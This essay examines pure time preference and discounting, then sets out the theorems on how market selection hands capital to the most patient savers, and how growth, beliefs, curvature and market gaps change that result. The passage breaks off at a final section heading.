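# Long-run selection for patient agents, and whether it would be an improvement

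## Patience, discounting and the question of improvement

People tend to care less about a good the longer they must wait for it, partly for everyday reasons such as the chance of dying first. Economists call the rest pure time preference, the lower weight that someone gives a benefit merely because it comes later. An agent with little pure time preference is patient. Under certain conditions, when savers compete for long enough, the most patient come to own nearly everything, and several writers have based forecasts on this result. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, suggested that if selection determines what our descendants want, they will be "Bayesians who do not discount future consumption", meaning people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and give consumption the same weight whenever it occurs. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital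 in the 22nd Century*, argue that once machines can do all the work, the world's wealth will pass to people who start out rich, invest well and are unusually patient, or at least save as if they were.

One of those heirs would be almost indifferent between a good dinner tonight and an equally good one in a thousand years, whether for herself or for somebody else. If the later dinner came with a slightly better dessert, she would give up tonight's. She may have outgrown a human failing, the habit of giving too little weight to the distant future, or she may have lost a human good, the hold that the present moment has on someone living it. To decide which, we first need to know exactly what she lacks, because much of what looks like impatience is something else.

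### What a rate of pure time preference measures

The economist Paul Samuelson published the standard formula in 1937, in an article of five pages. An agent ranks plans for consuming c₀ this year, c₁ next year and so on by the sum

U = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …, where β = 1/(1 + ρ).

Here u(c) is utility, the well-being from a year's consumption. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is a discount rate on utility. The discount factor, β, is the weight of next year's utility relative to this year's. Each further year of delay multiplies the weight by β again, so utility k years away has a weight of βᵏ. An agent with ρ = 0 has β = 1 and gives equal goods equal weight whenever they occur, which philosophers call temporal neutrality.

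| ρ per year | β | Weight of a benefit 50 years away | 200 years away | 1,000 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| 3% | 0.971 | 0.23 | 0.003 | about 1 in 7 trillion |

A discount rate (ρ) of 1 per cent a year looks like mild impatience over a lifetime, but over a thousand years it comes close to indifference, because a good that far away would have to be some 21,000 times as large to match the same good today. For the distant good to have at least half the weight of the same good today, ρ would have to be below about 0.07 per cent a year.

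Samuelson did not claim that people behave this way. He called the assumption "completely arbitrary" and disavowed any connection with welfare, according to the history of the idea in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002). The paper uses "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen, and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate utility over delayed utility. Irving Fisher, an American economist of the early twentieth century, had drawn a diagram that isolates pure time preference as the premium a person puts on this year's consumption over next year's when she has the same amount in both.

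### Other reasons to discount

Real choices seldom meet Fisher's condition, and at least three considerations besides impatience lead people to value later goods less.

One is the risk that the good never arrives, or that its owner is no longer there to enjoy it. The Scottish economist John Rae remarked in 1834 that sailors and soldiers are prodigals, and that people who spent freely in the West Indies or New Orleans lived economically once they moved to healthy parts of Europe. Their odds of survival had changed, but presumably their attitude to time had not. If a perfectly patient agent faces a 1 per cent chance each year that a promised benefit will fall through, she should give a benefit due in 50 years a weight of 0.605. This is almost exactly the weight in the table for an agent with ρ = 1% who faces no risk, so someone who watched only their choices could not tell the two agents apart.

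Another is growing wealth. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people consume twice as much after 35 years, and an extra pound does less for someone who already has plenty. How much less depends on the curvature of utility, θ. With θ = 1, which is logarithmic utility, the pound adds half as much well-being to a person who consumes twice as much; with θ = 2 it adds a quarter as much. The Ramsey equation, which bears the name of the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines this effect with pure time preference:

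r = ρ + θg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption and r is the discount rate on consumption, as distinct from the discount rate on utility. The philosopher Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the values that different authorities have put into it. A French government report of 2005 took ρ to be zero and still discounted at 4 per cent, because it set both growth (in per cent) and curvature at 2. In the dispute over climate policy, Nicholas Stern arrived at 1.4 per cent and William Nordhaus at 5 per cent. Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 points of that gap (Stern used 0.1 per cent, Nordhaus 1 per cent) and the growth term for the other 2.7. As Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, puts it, the growth argument uses time as a proxy. If later people turned out poorer than earlier ones, the same argument would give their goods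 more weight.

The return on investment also matters to a patient person. At 5 per cent a year, about 9 pence invested today becomes a pound in 50 years. She should therefore refuse to pay 20 pence for a scheme that delivers the same pound, since investing 9 pence would do as much for the future. Greaves separates the question of whether a project is better than consuming the money now, which the Ramsey equation answers, from the question of whether it is better than the other available investments, which depends on their returns. The return on those investments is therefore not an extra term in the Ramsey equation.

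Limited foresight can look like impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes agents who are perfectly patient but can only estimate the value of future events, through noisy mental simulations. A sensible agent adjusts a noisy estimate towards her prior expectation, so she responds less to the future than its true value warrants. She therefore behaves as if she discounted the future even though her ρ is zero, which Gabaix and Laibson call as-if discounting.

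The heir with the two dinners does not discount the later dinner merely for being later. She may still give it less weight because she doubts it will happen or expects the people of that time to be very well fed, so she need not give up everything for the year 3000.

### Steady impatience and the kind that reverses itself

Samuelson's formula uses the same ρ for every delay, so impatience is constant. If an agent prefers one dated reward to another, postponing both by a month doesn't change her preference, and when the time comes she still agrees with her earlier plan.

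Many people do not discount the future at a constant rate. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The two choices differ only in how soon the first payment comes. The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate is high for short delays and lower for long ones. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent.

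The evidence that discount rates fall with delay is mixed. Frederick and colleagues pooled the published estimates and found no such fall once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. Daniel Read (2001) measured discounting over three successive eight-month periods and found roughly equal rates in each. Most of the experiments on reversal record two choices that a person makes on the same day, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that she would actually switch from the $110 to the $100 when the month is up.

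If she does switch, and knows it, then like a drinker or a dieter she cannot rely on her future self to carry out her present plan, and may look for ways to commit herself to it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie calls this a "fundamental human mistrust of future selves."

A steadily impatient person avoids that problem, though she may have a milder one, which is regretting her choices afterwards. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but gives each further day of the future 60 per cent less weight than the day before it, while weighting past and present days equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because two at 40 per cent of the weight are worth only 0.8 of a Tuesday doughnut. He still agrees on Tuesday, but on Wednesday both days count the same for him and he wishes he had waited. He could have foreseen this regret on Monday,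 but unlike the hyperbolic discounter, he never tries to change a plan while he still can.

A person can have either trait without the other. Someone with ρ = 3% may keep every resolution she makes, and someone who breaks all of hers may still care a great deal about her old age. People would agree much more readily that the heirs are better off without the reversals than that they are better off without ρ.

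### One life and the lives after it

Patience can also mean either prudence, the weight a person gives to her own later years, or concern for people who will live after her. Rae listed habits of reflection and self-restraint separately from "the social and benevolent affections" as causes of saving. The two need not go together. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that people care less about the money they leave to their heirs than about their own later consumption, and that around half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend.

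Economic models tend not to distinguish between a single long life and a line of generations, because the agent in them is often a household that lives forever. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, points out that the difference matters a great deal. If the household represents one very long life, an impatient household that ends up with nothing has followed its own plan to consume more in the early years. He adds that whether others should accept the resulting inequality is a separate ethical question. If the household represents a family, the later generations who end up poor never chose the plan, and nobody is responsible for the family, generation or degree of patience they were born into.

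The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's psychological connections with her later selves weaken over time, so that those selves come to resemble other people, and that it therefore cannot be irrational to care about them somewhat less. His claim was about what is reasonable, and it may hold even if no one discounts for that reason. In 2002, Shane Frederick found no relation between how much people discounted money and how much they felt they had changed, or would change, over five years.

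Anybody with a human lifespan who cares as much about a thousand years from now as about tonight can only do so out of concern for others. An agent that lasts that long could do so out of prudence about its own future. A future owner of most of the world's capital might have either motive, and someone who admires concern for others has no particular reason to admire prudence.

### Selection without intention

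A population can become more patient because its individual members do. In Hayashi's own model, households invest in patience, chiefly through education, and lose it if they stop investing. Market selection, in which some agents' shares of wealth grow and others' shrink, does not require any agent to become more patient.

Suppose two people have equal fortunes. One saves enough for her fortune to grow by 3 per cent a year, the other enough for 2 per cent, and their heirs do the same. After a century the first line owns 73 per cent of their combined wealth, and after five centuries more than 99 per cent. The first line reaches this share without persuading or defeating the second, whose own fortune has grown about twenty-thousandfold. But if the preferences of wealth owners are weighted by wealth, they are now almost entirely those of the first line.

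The economist Armen Alchian stated the principle for firms in 1950. Those that make profits survive, and it "does not matter through what process of reasoning or motivation" they came to make them. He compared the process to a race in which the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, add that selection can work only on the types of behaviour already present. If nobody in the population has a ρ near zero, the winners will be its least impatient members, who may still be quite impatient.

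Alchian's point about motives also applies to savers. A fortune's growth depends on how much its owner reinvests and at what return, and she may reinvest out of patience, habit, rivalry or a dislike of spending. In the theorems, saving is more closely tied to patience because savers choose how much to save according to their preferences. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that under certain conditions discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Outside the theorems, a high saving rate is weak evidence that the saver is patient (has a low ρ).

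### Judging a change of values

How patient agents gain influence has some bearing on whether the result is an improvement. When people change their minds after hearing an argument, the change is at least some evidence that the new view is better. A shift in shares of wealth doesn't provide that evidence, because it happens without anyone hearing an argument. One might still trust the process because evolution has led to so much that people value. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view and gives two reasons to doubt it. Past progress may have been luck, and even if it was to some extent inevitable, nothing guarantees that the trend will continue.

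Choosing whose values to judge by nearly settles whether selection for patience counts as an improvement. Most people today discount the future, so a world that gives no special weight to the present is likely to look wrong to them. The patient agents who succeed them will presumably be just as content with their own outlook.

Hanson addresses half of this problem in *Long Views Are Coming*, where he looks forward to the day when the dominant actors take a long view, which he writes "seems a very good thing". He concedes that powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of the humans then alive give him pause. But he replies that if ordinary humans discount the future, holding strictly to their preferences means neglecting the future for ever. This is a fair reply to anyone who would make present preferences final. It does not show that a ρ of zero is better, because Hanson counts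 giving the far future less weight as neglect, and whether doing so is a fault is the question in dispute. Much of the neglect he describes also has other causes. Long-term plans are often bad, and a planner can enjoy a comfortable career before anyone finds out that a fifty-year plan has failed. Better forecasting and accountability could correct that without changing anyone's ρ.

A less partial standard is idealized reflection, meaning what someone would value with full information, clear thought and a vivid awareness of the alternatives. It can be used to test near bias, the preference for a smaller good now over a larger one later only because it is nearer. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures on a diminished scale. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian economist of the generation before, thought that people form an incomplete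 picture of their future wants, through weak imagination or lack of effort. Rae attributed the distortion to the excitement that an object arouses when it is present. If any of these accounts fully explains near bias, the bias should fade once a person pictures the distant dinner as fully as tonight's. The heirs would then be free of a mistake that their impatient ancestors would have admitted to on reflection.

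But suppose she pictures both dinners equally well, sets aside risk, wealth and interest, and still wants hers tonight. Then her preference does not come from a failure of imagination, and heirs without it may lack something she would have chosen to keep. Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from Samuelson's formula do not generally regard their choices as errors. This is only weak evidence in her favor, since the people in those experiments were far from having full information or a vivid view of the alternatives.

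Reflection also has to start from someone's existing concerns, so an impatient person and a patient heir might each reason without error and still disagree. Or they might agree on a mixed answer, that the heirs treat later generations better but enjoy their own leisure less.

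## Why the most patient savers end up owning the capital

Two people have equal fortunes, earn the same return and have no wages. Both have logarithmic utility, but her rate of time preference, ρ, is 1 per cent a year and his is 3 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the best plan is to consume the fraction ρ of wealth each year and invest the rest, so she spends 1 per cent of her fortune annually and he spends 3 per cent of his. If the return is r, her wealth grows at r − 1% and his at r − 3%, so the ratio of her wealth to his grows at 2 per cent a year whatever the return. After 100 years she holds 88 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 500 years 99.995 per cent.

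The spending rule follows from the Ramsey equation, r = ρ + θg, where r now stands for the return. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), consumption grows at r − ρ along the best plan, and wealth grows at the same rate only if the saver spends a fraction ρ of it. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the saver richer and so readier to spend, and with logarithmic utility these two effects cancel. For other values of θ they do not cancel, and growth then affects who ends up owning the capital.

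In this example only the gap between the two rates and the time elapsed matter.

| Gap in ρ | Patient saver's share after 100 years | After 500 years | After 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| 0.5 points | 62% | 92% | 99.995% |
| 0.1 points | 52% | 62% | 88% |

Even if he begins with a million times her wealth, she catches up in about 690 years. A smaller difference in patience slows the process much more. When the two differ by only a tenth of a point, the change that took 100 years in the opening case takes 2,000, so competition among savers who are all very patient is slow.

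### Ramsey's two classes

Most people earn wages, and the return on capital falls when savers accumulate enough of it. Ramsey (1928) took account of both in the last two pages of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. He imagined families that live for ever, each with its own constant discount rate, ρ. In his model, the amount of labour is fixed, so the country's income depends only on its capital, and the rate of interest is what one more unit of capital adds to that income. A finite income, x₁, gives a family the greatest utility it can conceive of, which Ramsey called bliss. Nobody can survive on less than x₂.

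A family whose discount rate ρ is below the rate of interest gains by waiting, so its spending rises over time. A family whose ρ is above the rate of interest spends early, and its spending falls. Rising spending can stop only at bliss and falling spending only at subsistence, so in equilibrium, when nobody's spending is changing, society is divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." If m of the n families have a ρ below the rate of interest, national income must equal mx₁ + (n − m)x₂, where x₁ is a family's spending at bliss and x₂ its spending at subsistence. Since m depends on the rate of interest, and the rate of interest depends on the amount of capital, these conditions generally determine m, the rate of interest and the amount of capital.

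Ramsey's upper class can be large because a family at bliss has no use for more income. It stops accumulating, so families who are somewhat less patient can own capital too. If extra consumption always adds something to well-being, however small, the most patient families never stop accumulating, and in later versions of the model they end up owning all the capital.

He also argued only about the equilibrium, and did not show that a society starting elsewhere would reach it. For the simpler case in which everyone has the same ρ, he remarked that equilibrium might be centuries away, or that an economy might approach it forever without reaching it.

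### The steady state when nobody can borrow

Robert Becker proved the conjecture half a century later in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). The households in his model live forever and earn wages. They can own capital but cannot borrow, and the model has no bliss. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) sets out the same model in continuous time, which Ramsey also used.

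Suppose that capital is scarce at first and its return exceeds every household's ρ. Households save, and each addition to the capital stock earns less than the one before. Eventually the return drops below the ρ of the least patient household, which starts consuming its capital. Others follow as the return keeps falling. The most patient household gains by saving as long as the return exceeds its own ρ, so the return settles only when it equals the lowest ρ in the population. If it fell further, even that household would start consuming its capital, and the resulting scarcity would push the return back up.

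Everyone else now earns a return on capital below their own discount rate, ρ, so they spend more than their income until they own nothing. They would then borrow to keep spending at that rate, but they cannot, so they spend exactly their wages.

No other steady state is possible. In a steady state, every household's consumption is constant. A household that owns capital keeps its consumption constant only if the return equals its ρ, so all owners of capital must have the same ρ. If that ρ were not the lowest in the population, the most patient household would face a return above its own ρ, so its consumption would grow and the economy would not be in a steady state.

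An impatient household can run down a fortune within a few decades. Suppose the return has settled at 1 per cent and a household with ρ = 3% and logarithmic utility owns ten times its annual wage. Its best plan is to consume about 1.8 times its wage at first and then cut consumption by 2 per cent a year, which uses up the capital in 30 years. The saver with the same ρ in the opening example never quite reached zero, because he had no wages and would have had nothing to live on. This household can spend all its capital because it can then live on its wages.

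Owning all the capital also does not mean owning everything. Suppose there are 100 equally productive households, and capital receives a third of output and loses 5 per cent of its value each year. If the lowest ρ is 1 per cent, the capital stock is worth about five and a half years of output, and a single household owns all of it. The more patient that household is, the lower the return on its capital, and here the return is so low that the household accounts for only about 9 per cent of all consumption, or nine times as much as each of the others.

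Becker's result, like Ramsey's argument, concerned the steady state. Mitra and Sorger proved that the economy converges to it. From some finite date onward, the most patient household owns all the capital, and wages, returns and everyone's consumption then approach their steady-state values. This holds for any initial distribution of capital, even if the most patient household starts with none. The theorem sets no upper limit on that date, and it assumes that one household is strictly more patient than the rest.

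In discrete time, where households make their saving decisions once per period, the result is weaker. In 1987 Becker and Ciprian Foias proved that every household except the most patient must return to owning nothing again and again, but it need not stay there. Michael Stern constructed an example in which an impatient household's capital never permanently disappears. Fluctuations make this possible. If the economy alternates between years of plentiful and scarce capital, even an impatient household may save in a year of high wages for one of low wages and high returns.

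Becker and Foias showed that this cannot happen if total income from capital rises whenever the capital stock does, which is true whenever capital receives a fixed share of output. Becker, Ram Dubey and Tapan Mitra later weakened the condition to require only that the largest income any one household could have rises with the capital stock. Stern's example is a counterexample to the discrete-time theorem, but the impatient households in it still repeatedly lose all they have, and the exception disappears when households can adjust their saving continuously.

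### Borrowing against wages

The ban on borrowing protects the wages of impatient households, though it looks like a hardship for them and they would vote to lift it. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, let households borrow up to the present value of their next N years of wages. In the steady state, every household but the most patient has borrowed up to its limit, and the most patient one owns the capital and is owed everyone else's debts.

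The impatient then pay interest for ever. If each impatient household can borrow against N years of wages, it ends up consuming a fraction βᴺ of its wage, where β is the discount factor of the most patient household. With β at 0.99, that fraction is 90 per cent when N is 10, about 61 per cent when N is 50, 37 per cent when N is 100, and less than 1 per cent when N is 500. Total consumption is the same whatever the limit. Easier credit lets the impatient spend more at the start but transfers a larger share of later consumption to their creditor.

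As N grows without limit, this outcome approaches one that Truman Bewley described in 1982 for complete markets. Markets are complete when people can trade claims to consumption at every future date and in every possible circumstance. A worker in such a market can sell all her future wages today. If she is sufficiently impatient, she will sell nearly all her wages from the distant future, so having a wage no longer guarantees her anything to live on.

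How much the impatient lose thus depends on what lenders will accept as security. Few lenders would advance money against wages 50 years off, so in that respect Becker's version describes present arrangements better. Being unable to borrow against future wages protects the impatient only while there are wages to earn, which becomes important under full automation.

### Why complete markets eliminate the impatient

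With complete markets one can prove the result without following anybody's saving from year to year. The proof in Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, starts from the fact that trade in such markets leaves no mutually beneficial exchange undone. This ties together everyone's marginal utility, which is the extra utility that a person would get from one more unit of consumption. For each person i, at every date t and after every history of events,

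λᵢ βᵢᵗ pᵢ u′ᵢ(cᵢ) = η.

Here u′ᵢ(cᵢ) is the marginal utility of i's consumption, and pᵢ is the probability she assigned in advance to the history that occurred. The weight λᵢ is fixed and depends on what she brought to the market. The right-hand side, η, is the social value of one more unit of consumption at that date and after that history, and is the same for everybody.

Write this condition down for a patient trader A and an impatient trader B, and divide one by the other. The social value η cancels, which leaves

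u′_B(c_B) / u′_A(c_A) = κ (β_A / β_B)ᵗ (p_A / p_B),

where κ is a constant. Suppose first that they agree about all probabilities, so that the last factor is 1. With β_A = 0.99 and β_B = 0.97, the ratio of B's marginal utility to A's is multiplied by about 8 over a century and by about 27,000 over five centuries, and it goes on growing without limit.

For the ratio of B's marginal utility to A's to grow without limit, either A's must fall to zero or B's must rise without limit. A's cannot fall to zero, because A would have to consume ever more, and total consumption in this model stays below a fixed ceiling. So B's marginal utility must rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption falls towards zero, an outcome this literature calls vanishing.

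The result also holds when utility isn't logarithmic. A and B may differ in the curvature of their utility, and so in how much they dislike risk, as long as marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The ceiling on total consumption matters because, in an economy that grows fast enough, curvature also affects who survives.

### Patience against accuracy

The last factor in the equation, p_A / p_B, accounts for differences in beliefs. Someone who gave a low probability to what actually happened will have bought little consumption for that case and spent the money instead on claims that would have paid off in cases that never arose. Making this mistake once causes a single loss, but making it year after year causes losses that compound exactly as those from impatience do.

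Complete markets and a ceiling on total consumption are the conditions under which Blume and Easley proved in 2006 that only discount factors and beliefs decide who survives. For a series of independent events with constant odds, such as coin tosses, one number summarizes the two. It is the survival index,

s = log β − I, where I = Σ q log(q / q̂).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where q is the true probability of an outcome and q̂ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The term I is the relative entropy, which is zero for a trader whose beliefs are right and positive for everyone else. Any trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes. Since log β is close to −ρ when ρ is small, an error in beliefs has a similar effect to increasing ρ.

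Suppose that the market turns once a year on the toss of a fair coin. A patient trader has β = 0.99 but is convinced that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Her error is

I = ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

Log 0.99 is −0.0101, so her index is −0.0305. A less patient trader with β = 0.97 who knows that the coin is fair has an index of log 0.97, which is also −0.0305. Misjudging the coin lowers her index as much as raising ρ by two percentage points would.

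The two traders' indices are not quite equal. The accurate trader is ahead by about two parts in a million a year, so according to the theorem the patient one vanishes. But each toss shifts the ratio of their marginal utilities up or down by about a fifth, and the accurate trader's advantage would take about nine billion tosses to match the typical effect of luck. Over any period of interest, luck determines which of them is rich. If two traders' indices are exactly equal, neither vanishes, and each owns nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others.

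An impatient trader with accurate beliefs will therefore drive out a more patient one whose errors are large enough. If the errors are small enough that the patient trader wins, long-run market prices will reflect that trader's mistaken beliefs. Anyone who concludes from the theorems that patient agents will end up owning the capital has to assume that these agents are not also worse informed.

That assumption becomes easier to defend if people learn. Blume and Easley consider traders who begin uncertain about the odds and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability as results come in. A trader with more unknown quantities to estimate learns more slowly, and will vanish against an equally patient rival who has fewer. But this handicap grows only with the logarithm of time, while the effect of a difference in patience grows in proportion to time. One extra unknown quantity creates a handicap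 of roughly half the logarithm of the number of periods elapsed, which an advantage of 0.1 per cent a year in β offsets within a few thousand years. Among traders who all eventually learn the truth, the most patient therefore win, however slowly they learn.

Traders can learn the truth only if it is among the possibilities they take seriously. If a trader never doubts her mistaken estimate of 60 per cent, it costs her money every year.

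### Mortal savers and newcomers

All these proofs are about agents or families that live forever and whose patience never changes. Ramsey also worked out what happens when people have no heirs to care about, so that each person starts working life with no capital and spends whatever they accumulate before death. The patient save when young and the very impatient borrow, but nobody leaves a fortune behind, and society does not divide into two classes. Total capital depends on the interest rate and on how patience is distributed among people.

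Inheritance alone doesn't restore the conjecture. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop 1998) models an economy in which a fixed fraction of people die each year and their descendants inherit the family's wealth. Each heir's patience, β, is drawn at random, independently of the parent's. People in the model don't save for their heirs, and leave money only because they die before spending it.

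At a constant return r (after depreciation) and a yearly chance of death d, a person accumulates wealth if her discount factor is at least

β* = 1 / ((1 + r)(1 − d)).

With a return of 4 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of death, β* is 0.981, or a ρ of about 1.9 per cent. People more patient than this grow richer, and if they live long enough they stop working and live on their investments. Less patient people spend down their inheritance and end up living on their wages. As long as both kinds of people are born, and wages and returns stay constant, the distribution of wealth converges to the same stable shape from any starting point, in which many people own some capital. Patient people are richer on average, but no family keeps its advantage forever, because an impatient heir eventually spends it.

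How much this exception matters depends on how closely heirs resemble their parents in patience. Andolfatto and Redekop assume no resemblance, so selection for patience cannot accumulate across generations. If patient parents tend to have patient heirs, several patient heirs in a row become more likely, and wealth should be more concentrated. Becker's model applies again if an owner never dies or can ensure that her successor is as patient as she is.

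Newcomers can have a similar effect. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied an economy whose population grows as new people arrive, who live forever but start with no wealth. Existing households do not plan for these newcomers. When capital can readily substitute for labour and utility has constant curvature, the economy has a single steady state in per-person terms. In that state, either the most patient own all the capital, as Ramsey conjectured, or some less patient people own capital too.

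A likely mechanism is that newcomers with no wealth pull the average down, so average wealth stays level only if established patient owners keep getting richer. They get richer only while the return on capital exceeds their ρ. If the return is also at or above the ρ of the next most patient group, that group has a reason to hold capital too. Bouché and Pakhnin found that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from the first form to the second. Fiscal policy can therefore affect whether the most patient own everything, even when nobody's preferences change and nobody dies.

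Patience might also depend on wealth. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey assumed that people become less patient as they grow richer, so that the poor accumulate capital, the rich draw theirs down, and people with the same preferences end up equally wealthy. Andolfatto and Redekop object that people who have built up fortunes don't appear to save less as their fortunes grow. If they are right, Lucas and Stokey's assumption is of little use for predicting who will own the capital.

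### When the market has gaps

Incomplete markets can also reverse the result by letting people save more because of mistaken beliefs. In an example from Blume and Easley, two equally patient traders can save only by buying a single asset from a third trader. The asset returns twice what they put in. One of them knows this, while the other believes in every period that it will return three times as much. Both have the same utility function, with curvature low enough (θ = ½) that a higher expected return leads to more saving, so the mistaken trader saves more.

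The accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths of his. Both earn the same actual return, so his wealth relative to hers grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth in period 1, she holds 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth by period 10 and less than 0.05 per cent by period 20. Even so, given what she knows, saving more would make her worse off by her own standards.

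In a complete market, she could have profited from his error. He is certain of an outcome that never happens, so she would sell him claims that pay only if it does. Without such claims, his false belief affects how much he saves, but he never loses a bet on it. In Blume and Easley's more elaborate version, each trader gives some probability to what the other expects, and the optimist does vanish once the missing claims are on sale.

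Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found a case in which patience also fails to help. In their market, people can hold only money and one risky asset, and the trader who disappears is patient and has accurate beliefs.

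## What competition rewards besides patience

Even in complete markets, the most patient saver can end up with almost nothing if the economy keeps growing, because saving then also depends on the curvature of utility, θ. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, especially if their θ is high.

### Growth and curvature

According to the Ramsey equation, a saver's consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ, where r is the return. If total consumption grows at rate g and one saver does nearly all the consuming, her consumption must also grow at g, so the return must equal her ρ + θg. At that return, anyone else's consumption grows faster than g if their ρ + θg is lower than hers, and slower if it is higher. The saver with the lowest ρ + θg therefore ends up with nearly all the consumption.

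The trader with the lowest score survives on this index, unlike on the index log β − I, where the highest score wins. The two indexes are compatible, and Blume and Easley derive a version that covers growth, beliefs and curvature together. In effect, the trader with the lowest ρ + I + θg survives, where I again measures the error in a trader's beliefs.

In an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, Anna, with ρ = 0 and θ = 3, scores 6 per cent, and Ben, with ρ = 2 per cent and θ = 1, scores 4 per cent. Anna loses even though she gives equal weight to all times. If they start with equal consumption, her share of total consumption is 29 per cent after 100 years, 2 per cent after 500 and less than 0.1 per cent after 1,000. By then the return is close to 4 per cent, and she spends about 2.7 per cent of her wealth each year while Ben spends 2 per cent.

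Although Anna becomes negligible relative to Ben, after 1,000 years she consumes nearly 800,000 times as much as she did at the start. She spends more than Ben because she expects this growth, though she gives the present no more weight than he does.

Anna would win if growth were below 1 per cent a year, the rate at which the two scores are equal. Growth of 2 per cent for 10,000 years would multiply consumption by about 10⁸⁶, which is hard to imagine in any physical economy. Curvature may therefore matter most during an era of growth, and patience may decide the outcome afterwards. If growth fell to half a per cent after the first 1,000 years, and both savers had foreseen the fall, Anna would recover her half of consumption in another 2,000 years and then overtake Ben.

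Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. He too found that only the investor with the lowest index survives, and that this index depends on patience, risk aversion and the accuracy of beliefs. If everyone has the same preferences, investors with wrong beliefs vanish, though extremely slowly in his calibrations. But even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate the market.

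Rivalry can also change who survives. In *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), people judge their consumption against a standard that rises as others consume more. In a growing economy, the least risk-averse person survives when this habit is weak, and the most risk-averse person survives when it is strong. If everyone has the same θ, above 1, those with the strongest habits survive.

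In a simple version, utility depends on c/Xᵇ, where X is average consumption and b is the strength of the comparison. The index becomes ρ + θg − b(θ − 1)g. If Anna compares herself fully with others (b = 1), her score falls from 6 to 2 per cent and she beats Ben, whose logarithmic utility makes the comparison irrelevant to his saving. Comparing herself with others makes an extra pound worth more to her in a rich future, because everyone around her will be rich as well. She would outlast Ben because she wants to keep up, even though her patience hasn't changed.

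### The Kelly rule

The return on savings depends on how people invest them. John Kelly's 1956 rule for repeated betting is to choose the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and pays even money. Someone who stakes the same fraction of her wealth on heads in every round, and spends nothing, can expect the following.

| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per round | Growth of a typical fortune per round | Typical value of £1 after 100 rounds |
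|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4% | 1.2% | £3.18 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% | £7.49 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 78p |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | 3p |

A larger stake always raises the average gain, but beyond a certain point a few lucky bettors account for most of that average. A gambler who stakes half her wealth needs two wins to make up for one loss (1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125), but a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time gives her only about three wins for every two losses. The logarithm accounts for this because it measures compound growth.

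In a market, prices set the odds, and prices depend on what everyone else does. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley studied traders who each follow a fixed rule for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets. The rules need not come from preferences. The trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share eventually owns everything. A trader has such a rule if nobody saves a larger fraction of wealth and she divides her savings among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. Dividing savings this way is called the Kelly rule, and among traders who save at the same rate, the one who follows it ends up with all the wealth.

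A rational trader can lose to a Kelly bettor. With θ = 3, her best stake on the coin is about 7 per cent, which is smaller than his because she dislikes large swings in wealth more than he does. If both reinvest everything, her share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero. She can make up for this by spending less. If she spends 1 per cent of her wealth before each round and he spends 2 per cent, her typical fortune grows by about 0.15 per cent a round while his stays the same.

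This is consistent with the theorem that risk aversion makes no difference in complete markets without growth, because the two treat saving differently. In the 1992 model, a trader's saving rate is independent of her portfolio, so nothing offsets a cautious portfolio. In the theorem, the same preferences determine both, so saving adjusts to offset it.

Copying successful investors works less well than following a good rule. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) describes a trader who adopts the beliefs of whoever has done best so far. If two equally accurate rivals keep overtaking each other, the copier always switches a little late. The losses from these delays add up until the copier vanishes from the market, even if trading costs nothing.

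### When attitudes to risk and time differ

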